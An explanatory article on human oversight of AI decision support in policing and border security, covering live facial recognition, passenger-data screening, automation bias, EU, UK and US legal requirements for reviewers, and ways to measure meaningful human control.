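# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decision support in policing and security: perceived control and real oversight

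## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a police or security system?

Police forces, border agencies and security services use software to help decide whom to stop, question, detain or let through. Some programs compare faces in a crowd with photographs of people the police are looking for. Others check airline bookings against police databases, or estimate how likely a suspect is to offend again. These are decision support systems, which give a score, flag, match or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. If the output estimates how likely a person or event is to cause harm, or whether someone is wanted by the authorities, it is also an automated threat assessment.

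Law and police policy commonly require an officer, analyst or official to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This reviewer is the "human in the loop". The broader term is human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within EU institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active human involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. The EDPS also warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Whether a reviewer can prevent them depends largely on the stage at which they are involved and what they can see and change at that point.

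### From a face in the street to an arrest

On 6 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran live facial recognition for six hours on the High Street in Ilford. Cameras filmed passers-by while software compared their faces with a watchlist. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that the watchlist had 16,843 entries and that an estimated 18,285 faces passed the cameras. Police had chosen beforehand whose pictures to put on the list and where to place the cameras, and both choices affected every later result.

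The software scores each comparison by how alike the two faces are. A score leads to an alert only if it reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose, which in Ilford was 0.64. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a guide for police from the international police organisation and the UN's crime research institute, explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Some systems exceed 99% accuracy in ideal conditions but fall below 80% with side views or poor cameras.

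When a score clears the threshold, an alert appears on a screen with the two pictures. An officer, the reviewer, compares the faces and decides whether anyone should approach the person. Officers in the street can then ask for a name, check the records and decide what to do. Even a correct match leaves the police with a decision to make. Ilford produced 12 alerts, and the force counted all of them as correct. Seven led to an arrest, two to some other outcome and three to no action. In Harrow on the same day, six of 11 correct alerts led to no action.

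A person who reviews face recognition alerts can keep a false match from leading to a street stop, but can do very little about misses. If a wanted man's face scores 0.63, below the alert threshold, the reviewer never receives an alert, so whoever set the threshold has in effect decided his case.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A simple way to tell the different arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

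When a human is in the loop, a system's output has no effect until someone acts on it. At borders, for example, EU rules require human review of passenger name records, the booking data that airlines send to national authorities. Computers compare the records with police databases and risk patterns, and staff must then review each positive match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets a similar rule for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel permit: national authorities may not make a decision automatically because a traveller matches a risk indicator. The rule is not yet being applied to travellers because the launch of ETIAS is on hold indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit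 indefinitely* (2026).

A stricter definition came from the EU's expert group on AI, which in 2019 described human in the loop as the ability of a human to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor necessarily desirable, according to *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin.

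With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend this for low-risk systems. It is also considered in security work because there may be no time for closer control. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, describe a drone, apparently carrying a bomb, on its way to a sports stadium. A defence system predicts its path and picks the place where bringing it down should do least harm, and an operator can confirm that choice or veto it and pick another. The screen could look identical either way, but the operator is in the loop if the system waits for confirmation and on the loop if it goes ahead unless the operator objects.

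Under full automation, no human takes part in deciding the individual case. The United Kingdom uses it to grant most of its electronic travel authorisations, the permits that visitors who need no visa must obtain before they travel. Under the interior ministry's staff guidance, *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (Home Office, 2026), only an official can refuse a permit, and a case reaches an official only if the computer cannot establish the applicant's identity, finds potentially adverse information, or receives an admission of crime, war crimes, terrorism or extremism.

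Human in command means that people have authority over the system as a whole, deciding whether to have it, what to use it for and when to switch it off. INTERPOL and UNICRI give the example of a police unit that wants software to scan seized devices for messages that may be evidence of child sexual abuse. The agency has to determine beforehand whether the law allows this and whether a less intrusive tool would do, and officers should stop scanning once the investigation closes. A force can have this authority even if nobody carefully checks the system's individual outputs.

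### Turning the arrangement round

Christen and colleagues sort security systems by who occupies two levels. The operative level carries out the tasks of a mission. The oversight level chooses among the options for fulfilling it. With either a human or an AI at each level, there are four configurations:

- A: humans oversee humans, as in an ordinary chain of command.
- B: a human oversees an AI, which is what most policy on human control has in mind.
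- C: an AI oversees a human.
- D: an AI oversees another AI, which the authors set aside in 2023 as a distant possibility.

The scheme covers only specific missions and not the decision to use AI in the first place, so it does not include human in command.

Their doubts about configuration B rest partly on an experiment in which participants watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a lunar lander game and predicted whether each craft would land safely or crash. Participants were right 68% of the time when a human expert was flying and 58% of the time when an AI was. They also took longer over the AI's landings, and did not notice the difference when asked to estimate their own success. The ten-point gap may not carry over from a game to a custody suite, but a person who is supposed to catch a machine's errors still has to be able to recognise when one is likely. Their doubts also concern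 blame, since a human who nominally supervises an AI may become a "moral scapegoat" for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

In configuration C, the operator decides first. The AI shows the drone's path and the possible crash sites but recommends nothing, and it intervenes only if it detects signs of an error caused by stress or the operator makes a clearly wrong choice. A police equivalent would be a custody officer who records their own view of a suspect's risk before any software flags a possible error in it.

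Christen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a kindergarten party in a park. Under B, the AI picks the park because few people are there. The hurried supervisor accepts the choice, and many children die. Under C, the operator looks at who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The AI warns against this and recommends the park, but the operator makes the final decision knowing what is at stake. This makes it much clearer who is responsible, but it does not guarantee a better decision, and the operator still has to deal with a contrary recommendation while the drone is in the air.

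The lander experiment found that people are poor at foreseeing an AI's failures. It did not show that AI is good at foreseeing people's failures, so it supports C less than it might seem to. The authors accept that this must be shown first. They also want protocols for who is responsible once the AI has given advice, evidence that supervision by the AI reduces stress rather than adding to it, and a rule for when a human may override an AI veto. That rule partly brings back the original problem, because a person deciding whether to override a veto is again reviewing a machine's output.

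### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport and 10 of them are real threats. A screening system catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 98,991 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are correct, or about one in 112. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of travellers who are threats, *s* is the share of threats the system catches and *f* is the share of harmless travellers it flags. When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. For half the alerts to be correct, this system could flag only about one harmless traveller in 11,000.

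An agency would want a reviewer here because it cannot reasonably detain a thousand harmless people to find nine dangerous ones, and a person can often clear an alert quickly by noticing, for example, that a date of birth does not fit. If the reviewer correctly judges 95% of both true and false alerts, they will pass on about 50 false alerts and eight or nine true ones. Roughly one in seven of the people the police then stop will be a real threat. That is a large improvement, although most of the stops are still mistaken. This estimate also assumes that the reviewer and the system make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same misspelt name.

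Reviewing alerts is hard to do well. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time but miss all nine threats. Experience would do little to correct this habit, because the reviewer may not learn about a missed threat until much later, if at all.

Real systems vary a great deal. The European digital rights group EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, reports a European Commission estimate that automated analysis of passenger records wrongly identified five out of six of the people it flagged. In the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the German government told parliament that it had processed the data of 176.9 million air passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. Database matches produced 242,427 cases and risk patterns another 4,615. Staff reviewed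 all of them, passed on 100,406 and discarded the other 59% or so.

They used to discard far more, around 98% of hits in 2019, 93% in 2020 and 88% in 2021, according to *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022). It lists similar names and missing birth dates among the causes. The comparison is rough because the older figures count hits and the newer ones cases. Passing the review also does not prove that an alert was right. In 2025 officers found the passenger and confirmed a match with a person notice 12,819 times, and 1,556 of those notices were for arrest. Many of the other alerts concerned objects rather than people, and the government has no evaluation of what came of those.

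Live facial recognition can produce very few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 in a year when more than three million faces passed the cameras. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force has put its false alert rate at 0.0003%. Eight out of ten of the false alerts in that report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, an imbalance the force called statistically insignificant given the small sample.

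Even a false alert rate this low does not make an individual alert trustworthy everywhere. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is also a rate of about 0.0003%, though one false alert is too few to establish a rate. The difference is probably in how many people on the watchlist walked past.

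### Having the power, having the ability and feeling in control

If the last dozen alerts were all correct, the reviewer in Ilford may be tempted to accept the next one without adequate checking. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias, and it is the opposite of the difficulty facing the reviewer at the imaginary airport. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

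The EDPS sees the same bias in the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in northern England deployed in 2017. The tool sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes but a system's recommendation heavily shapes. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of bias, because officers who checked every score carefully would also agree often if the scores were usually right.

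Calling a reviewer "in control" can therefore mean that the rules give them the decision (formal power), that they can notice a wrong output and change what follows from it (actual control), or simply that they feel in control. Psychologists have a related measure, perceived behavioural control, which is a person's belief about how able and free they are to take a particular action, in this case overruling the system.

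British travel permits show that officials can have the formal power to decide but little discretion in using it. A human makes every refusal, but the Home Office tells these officials that they "must not apply discretion" and must refuse any applicant who fails the suitability requirements. They can still find that a criminal record belongs to somebody else, but once the facts are settled they have no control over the outcome. Refused applicants also cannot ask for a human to review the decision, on the grounds that a human has already made it, although applicants approved by the computer can.

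People may lack the ability to oversee a system even where the rules give them plenty of discretion. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) found from interviews with German police personnel that the relevant knowledge is split between different people. Investigators often do not understand how the systems work, and data analysts may not know enough about a case to judge what an output means for it. Each group may reasonably assume that the other has checked the output.

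People can underestimate or overestimate their ability to oversee a system. The EDPS describes operators who have the authority to override a system but hold back for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. These operators may have more control than they feel. The lunar lander players made the opposite mistake. They were worse at judging the AI than at judging the human pilot, but thought they were equally good at both.

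## What does the law require of the person who reviews the output?

The law on human review rarely places a duty on the reviewer personally. It regulates what the software maker builds and whom the police force assigns to review the output, or it forbids the force to make certain decisions unless a person takes part. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places the oversight duties on the "provider" who supplies a system and the "deployer" who uses it. A reviewer who approves every alert without scrutiny may face discipline at work, but under the Act the force must show that it chose and supported that person properly.

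Older rules depend mostly on whether a human took any part in the decision. The AI Act adds requirements about what that human can understand and change, but most of these requirements do not apply yet.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The older European rule is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police and criminal justice that the EU adopted in 2016. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country may authorise such decisions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

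The directive's prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if the police keep a man in custody only because a computer scored him as high risk, but if a custody officer reads the score and signs the order, the force can argue that a person decided. The directive does not specify how long the officer must spend on the review or what else she must consider. A force therefore has a much stronger legal reason to include a human reviewer than to make sure that the reviewer can do the job.

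Regulators have tried to close the gap by interpreting the law. The national data protection authorities wrote guidelines on the parallel rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, saying that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. They added that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports that the Dutch authority likewise holds that human intervention must contribute meaningfully and not just be symbolic.

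For airline passenger data, the Court of Justice of the EU has gone into more detail. In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), decided in June 2022, a Belgian human rights group challenged the national law that put the EU's passenger data directive into effect. The Court explained what the directive's individual human review of each match has to contain:

- Countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules to work with.
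- Reviewers need objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- They must document the review so that others can later check that it was lawful.
- Where the human review and the computer disagree, the authorities should give preference to the human result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because a traveller cannot effectively contest a match if nobody can tell why the program produced it. The reviewer cannot test the reason for such a match either.

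These requirements are much harder to satisfy with a signature alone, because a court has nothing to check if an analyst records only that she looked at a match. However, the ruling interprets the passenger data directive, so it does not automatically apply to risk scores used in custody suites.

### When the score is already the decision

The Court took a different approach in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

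The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have had to explain it.

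In policing, too, a central unit or contractor often produces a score and an officer elsewhere acts on it. If officers nearly always follow the score, a suspect could argue that the real decision was made before any human was involved. This argument is untested in policing and has some weaknesses. SCHUFA concerned the GDPR rather than the Law Enforcement Directive, whose wording is similar but not identical. The Court's concern about a gap in legal protection is also less pressing if the same force calculates the score and makes the decision.

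Strong reliance is also hard to recognise, because frequent agreement does not prove it. If a score is right 95% of the time, officers who catch every error will still follow it 95% of the time, which is close to the 100% expected of officers who check nothing. The Court did not have to distinguish between these groups, because nobody claimed that the banks were recalculating SCHUFA's scores.

### What a reviewer must be able to do under the AI Act

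The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives examples of police tools in this category, including software that estimates the danger to a domestic violence victim, scores the likelihood that a detained young person will reoffend, or flags internet users for possible extremist affiliation. Tools that predict where burglaries will happen, recognise gunshots or detect weapons are not on the Act's list of law enforcement uses. An operator who has seconds to judge whether a screen shows a gun may therefore have less legal support than a probation officer who has a week to read a file.

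A police force cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising draft guidelines from the Commission, explains that human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, by contrast, a human's participation can take a decision outside the prohibition.

Intelligence work is a large exception. According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system also used for ordinary policing must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

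The main provision for high-risk systems is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it so that the reviewer has five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate".

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A Dutch case shows how much this can involve. The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year, and that it relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it. A probation officer reviewing one file had little chance of discovering these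 problems, because such errors become visible when somebody compares many scores with what people went on to do.

The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The wording covers only awareness, so a maker might try to comply by adding a warning on the screen or a page in the manual, even if neither makes reviewers check more carefully.

The output is easy to misinterpret. An officer in Ilford could take a likeness score of 0.64 to mean a 64% chance that the person is the one wanted, which is wrong. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but an officer in Lyon or Hamburg, where it does, could make the same mistake.

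Reviewers must be free to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article gives them this formal power but does not protect a reviewer who overrules the system and is wrong, a situation that the operators described by the EDPS feared.

The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This is easy with a camera van. At an airport, switching off the screening software could force officers to either hold every passenger or let everyone through, and an analyst is unlikely to have the authority to make that choice alone.

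None of the five abilities helps with the wanted people whom the system misses, because they never reach the reviewer's screen.

### Whom the force must put in front of the screen

Article 14 deals mainly with what the maker has to supply. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, such as the police, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need.

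The article appears to require these qualities in the same people. That could be difficult where investigators and data analysts each have only part of the relevant knowledge, as Brandner and Louban found in Germany. A force could train the investigators or have the two groups review outputs together. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the maker has specified.

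Article 26 also requires forces to monitor how a system operates, generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined by the Act. A log could record when an alert appeared and when the officer confirmed it. If an officer regularly confirms alerts within two seconds, a supervisor has reason to doubt the review, although a long pause does not prove that the officer was thinking.

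Extra rules apply when police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must obtain authorisation from a court or similar authority beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They also may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. The court or other authority authorises the search but leaves the reviewer to check whether the face it finds belongs to the right person.

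### A second person for face matches

The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for faces in a crowd and is listed first in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 25. Requiring both to confirm also loses some true matches. If each officer recognises 95% of them, both will confirm about 90%. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because both are looking at the same blurred picture of the same lookalike. The benefit is smaller still if the second officer knows what the first decided.

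The Act leaves room for a fairly weak version of the check. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system (extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It adds that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log proves that two people pressed a button, but not that they looked separately or at all.

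EU or national legislators can waive the requirement for a second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This can be justified, for example when a suspected attacker is about to leave a station. But the exception covers entire fields, including those where a false match is most likely to lead to detention, and legislators could apply it to routine deployments as well as emergencies.

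### Predicting crime from a profile

Some systems are unlawful even with a reviewer. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits software that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, this is because people should be judged on what they have actually done.

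In the Law Enforcement Directive, "solely" concerns whether a human took part in the decision, but in Article 5 it concerns what the prediction is based on. If software labels a man a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts, an officer who agrees with the label adds no evidence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's position is that further elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful.

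The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if the assessment "is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" suggests that the officer needs facts pointing to the suspect before the software contributes anything. This is close to the arrangement that Christen and colleagues prefer, although the tool may still recommend an answer.

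The protection this gives depends on which facts count. One of the European Commission's examples of a permitted, high-risk system calculates the likelihood that a young person in police detention will reoffend. The Commission considers the condition met because the police use the tool after detention, when verifiable facts already link the person to a crime. But those facts concern the offence that led to the detention, not the future offence, which may never happen. On this reading, almost anyone in custody could lawfully receive a reoffending score. Any safeguard against the officer relying too much on that score would then have to come from Articles 14 and 26.

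### When the duties start to apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind any police force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will supervise compliance were all behind schedule.

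Systems already in use have separate dates, which matter a great deal because police forces tend to keep software for years.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New type of police system introduced on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Police system introduced earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Police system introduced earlier and not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |
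| Part of one of the EU's large border and justice databases, introduced before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The last date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* and covers systems such as ETIAS. The 2030 date for public authorities is better read as the final deadline for systems already on the market than as a general postponement for the police, because it was in the original Act and appears in an article about such systems. Some law firms describe it more broadly. Cooley lists it as a new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions it without limiting it to older systems.

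The grace period also covers every unchanged copy of a software model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a risk assessment tool in November 2027, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements. A force could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that was not designed to support the five abilities in Article 14, and have until August 2030 to correct this.

The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, as has a general duty on organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions. The 2026 regulation weakened the literacy duty, so organisations must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.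 Until the high-risk duties begin, a European officer who reviews risk scores therefore depends mainly on data protection law, national rules and whatever training the force chooses to provide.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European regulators had to read that test into the word "solely". The relevant UK provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, and a parallel set covers the police.

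The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An officer who had little more than a reoffending score would have difficulty passing. Interviewing the suspect and consulting the victim would strengthen the officer's position. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a human meaningfully. These regulations could clear up doubtful cases, or allow a government to approve minimal review.

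The law now also lets British police make many significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they inform the person affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. Police can omit these safeguards if, for example, informing a suspect would prejudice an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. In that case, the human review comes after the decision has taken effect, and the person affected may not know there is anything to challenge.

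The test of meaningful involvement could be difficult to apply where officials have no discretion, as in the refusal of British travel permits. An official who checks whether a criminal record belongs to the applicant could reasonably count as meaningfully involved, because a mistake would change the result. If the identity is certain and the rule allows only one outcome, she adds little that a computer could not, and the law does not make clear whether her involvement can still be meaningful.

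### The American rules for federal agencies

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets the rules for federal agencies. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. As in the EU, human oversight does not remove a system from the category.

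Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them. They must train and assess the people who operate the AI, make sure human oversight and accountability suit the use, and build in a fail-safe where practicable. They must also test systems before use and monitor them afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

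The memorandum is unusual in requiring agencies to assess the operators as well as the software, but it does not specify what skills the operators need. It also excludes national security systems and does not govern state or local police, who make most American arrests. Disputes about those arrests go to the courts. A judge in Kentucky ruled in one such dispute, involving facial recognition, in November 2026.

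### What each rule tests

The rules overlap, but a force that satisfies one may fail another.

| Rule | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Whether a person took part in the decision |
| Passenger data ruling | Whether the reviewer applied objective criteria and recorded the review |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the score determined the outcome |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design lets a person understand, question and reject outputs |
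| AI Act, Article 26 | The reviewer's competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Whether facts linked to a crime support the assessment |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether the person's involvement was meaningful |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training and assessment of operators, and oversight suited to the use |

If a well-trained officer has full authority to reject scores but is so busy that she accepts every one, her force would have a good case under most of Article 26, though she could object that it had not given her the necessary support. It would have a poor case under the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the scores would in effect determine her decisions. If an untrained officer rejected half the scores at random, they would not determine his decisions, but he would not be overseeing them competently.

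### Flexible wording and formal compliance

Much of this law relies on general terms such as "appropriate", "necessary" and "meaningful". There is a reasonable case for them, because the AI Act's high-risk category covers both a domestic violence score that an officer needs within minutes and a parole assessment that can take weeks. No fixed review time would suit both. The consequences of error also differ. An officer who wrongly lowers a domestic violence score may leave a victim without protection, while one who wrongly accepts a reoffending score may keep someone in custody. A legal quota for overrulings would be even worse than a fixed review time, because reviewers of an accurate system would have to reject correct outputs to meet it.

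Practitioners interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, say that oversight depends on whether the reviewer has enough knowledge, training and authority to realise that something may be wrong. They say a statute cannot prescribe in advance when a reviewer will realise this.

The argument against a vague standard is that an organisation can meet it with paperwork. A training certificate, a warning about automation bias and a button marked "reject" would do much to show compliance with Articles 14 and 26, even if no officer had ever rejected an output. More precise guidance may help, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk, leaving the duties to later guidelines. The delay has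 also removed the deadline pressure on forces to work out the details themselves.

The flexibility is easier to defend for methods than for results. A law could let each force decide how to organise its reviews and still require it to show that reviewers notice wrong outputs. The passenger data ruling comes closest to this, because its requirement to document each review gives outsiders something to examine. The American requirement to assess operators could move in this direction if agencies tested operators on cases where the AI is wrong.

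### Could reviewers vouch for their own control?

A custody officer may write in the file that he considered the risk score but reached his own decision. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, this note is some evidence that a person took part in the decision. If nobody challenges the decision, it may be the only evidence anyone sees. But it is weak evidence, because he could write the same note however little work he had done.

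The reviewer's statement counts for less under the other rules. The passenger data ruling requires a review against objective criteria, so a general assurance would not be enough. Under SCHUFA, the answer depends on what happens across many cases, which one officer may not know. A reviewer's feeling that he has the necessary competence or authority does not show that he has it. Under the British test, his account of how he reached the decision would be relevant, but a court would still have to consider how much the decision relied on the profile.

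Article 14 comes closest to requiring a particular state of mind of the reviewer, since he must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A strong feeling of control could count against him, because an officer who insists that the software never influences him seems less aware of the bias than one who admits that a high score makes him suspicious and explains how he guards against that influence.

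Specific reasons are more useful than assurances because someone else can check them. If an officer notes that the score counted an arrest belonging to the suspect's brother, a supervisor can check the record. But none of these laws sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch, and a force could comply with most of them without finding out what share its reviewers catch.

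## How can real control over an automated assessment be measured?

A police force can check whether its reviewers have what they need to control a system, such as a working override and access to the case file. It can also give reviewers outputs it knows to be right or wrong and count how often they accept or override each kind.

Checking whether the conditions for control are in place costs less than testing reviewers at work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, suggests confirming that an operator can take control at any time and assessing whether operators can supervise and intervene. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists may fail to show whether oversight works. The alternative is to watch reviewers work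 with the system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. These tests need money and expertise, and their results may not hold in other settings.

Either approach needs some idea of what control is, and the main accounts differ on whose control matters and what that person must be able to do.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person's whole task might be to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone who really affects the result may not understand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions:

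- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it, as Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains.

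"System" here includes the people and rules around the software. Suppose a custody officer reviews a high reoffending score and finds that one of the arrests behind it belongs to the suspect's brother. If she lowers the score and the custody decision changes, the system has tracked a relevant fact, even though the software got it wrong. The system fails to track that fact if force policy requires detention regardless of her correction.

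*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. An auditor could test for this by taking a closed file, changing one fact and putting it through the software and a reviewer again. Removing a wrongly recorded arrest should affect the result, but changing the suspect's surname should not.

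Tracing is less helpful for judging a reviewer, because the person who understands the system can be someone else. A force may satisfy the condition if its chief data officer knows the tool's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for it, even if the custody officer understands very little. The account is better suited to judging a whole institution than to testing whether a reviewer can catch a mistake.

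Kozlovski also objects that reasons do not always point to one best decision. Detaining a suspect may protect his former partner, but he may lose his job and his children may be left without a carer. Two conscientious officers could weigh this differently without either being wrong. In such cases there may be no single correct output for the software to give or the reviewer to restore, so a force should not count them as errors when it measures its reviewers.

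### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the individual. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

**Causal power** means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The custody officer has it only if she can enter a different score and whoever decides on detention uses that score instead of the original. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to matter, such as pressing a broken stop button. Advisers at Poland's employment service had something close to a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019, when the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. They had the authority to override the result,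 but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The officer needs to know which records the software used, what it leaves out and what will happen if she changes the score, but she doesn't need to understand its mathematics. Seeing the score first can reduce her access, because a high score may draw her attention to the facts that support it.

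**Self-control** means that the operator can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe exhaustion at the end of a night shift could take this away, and so could a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.

**Fitting intentions** means that the officer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. An officer may lack these intentions without being malicious. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees approved notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded quantity over accuracy. A custody officer under pressure to empty the cells faces a similar conflict.

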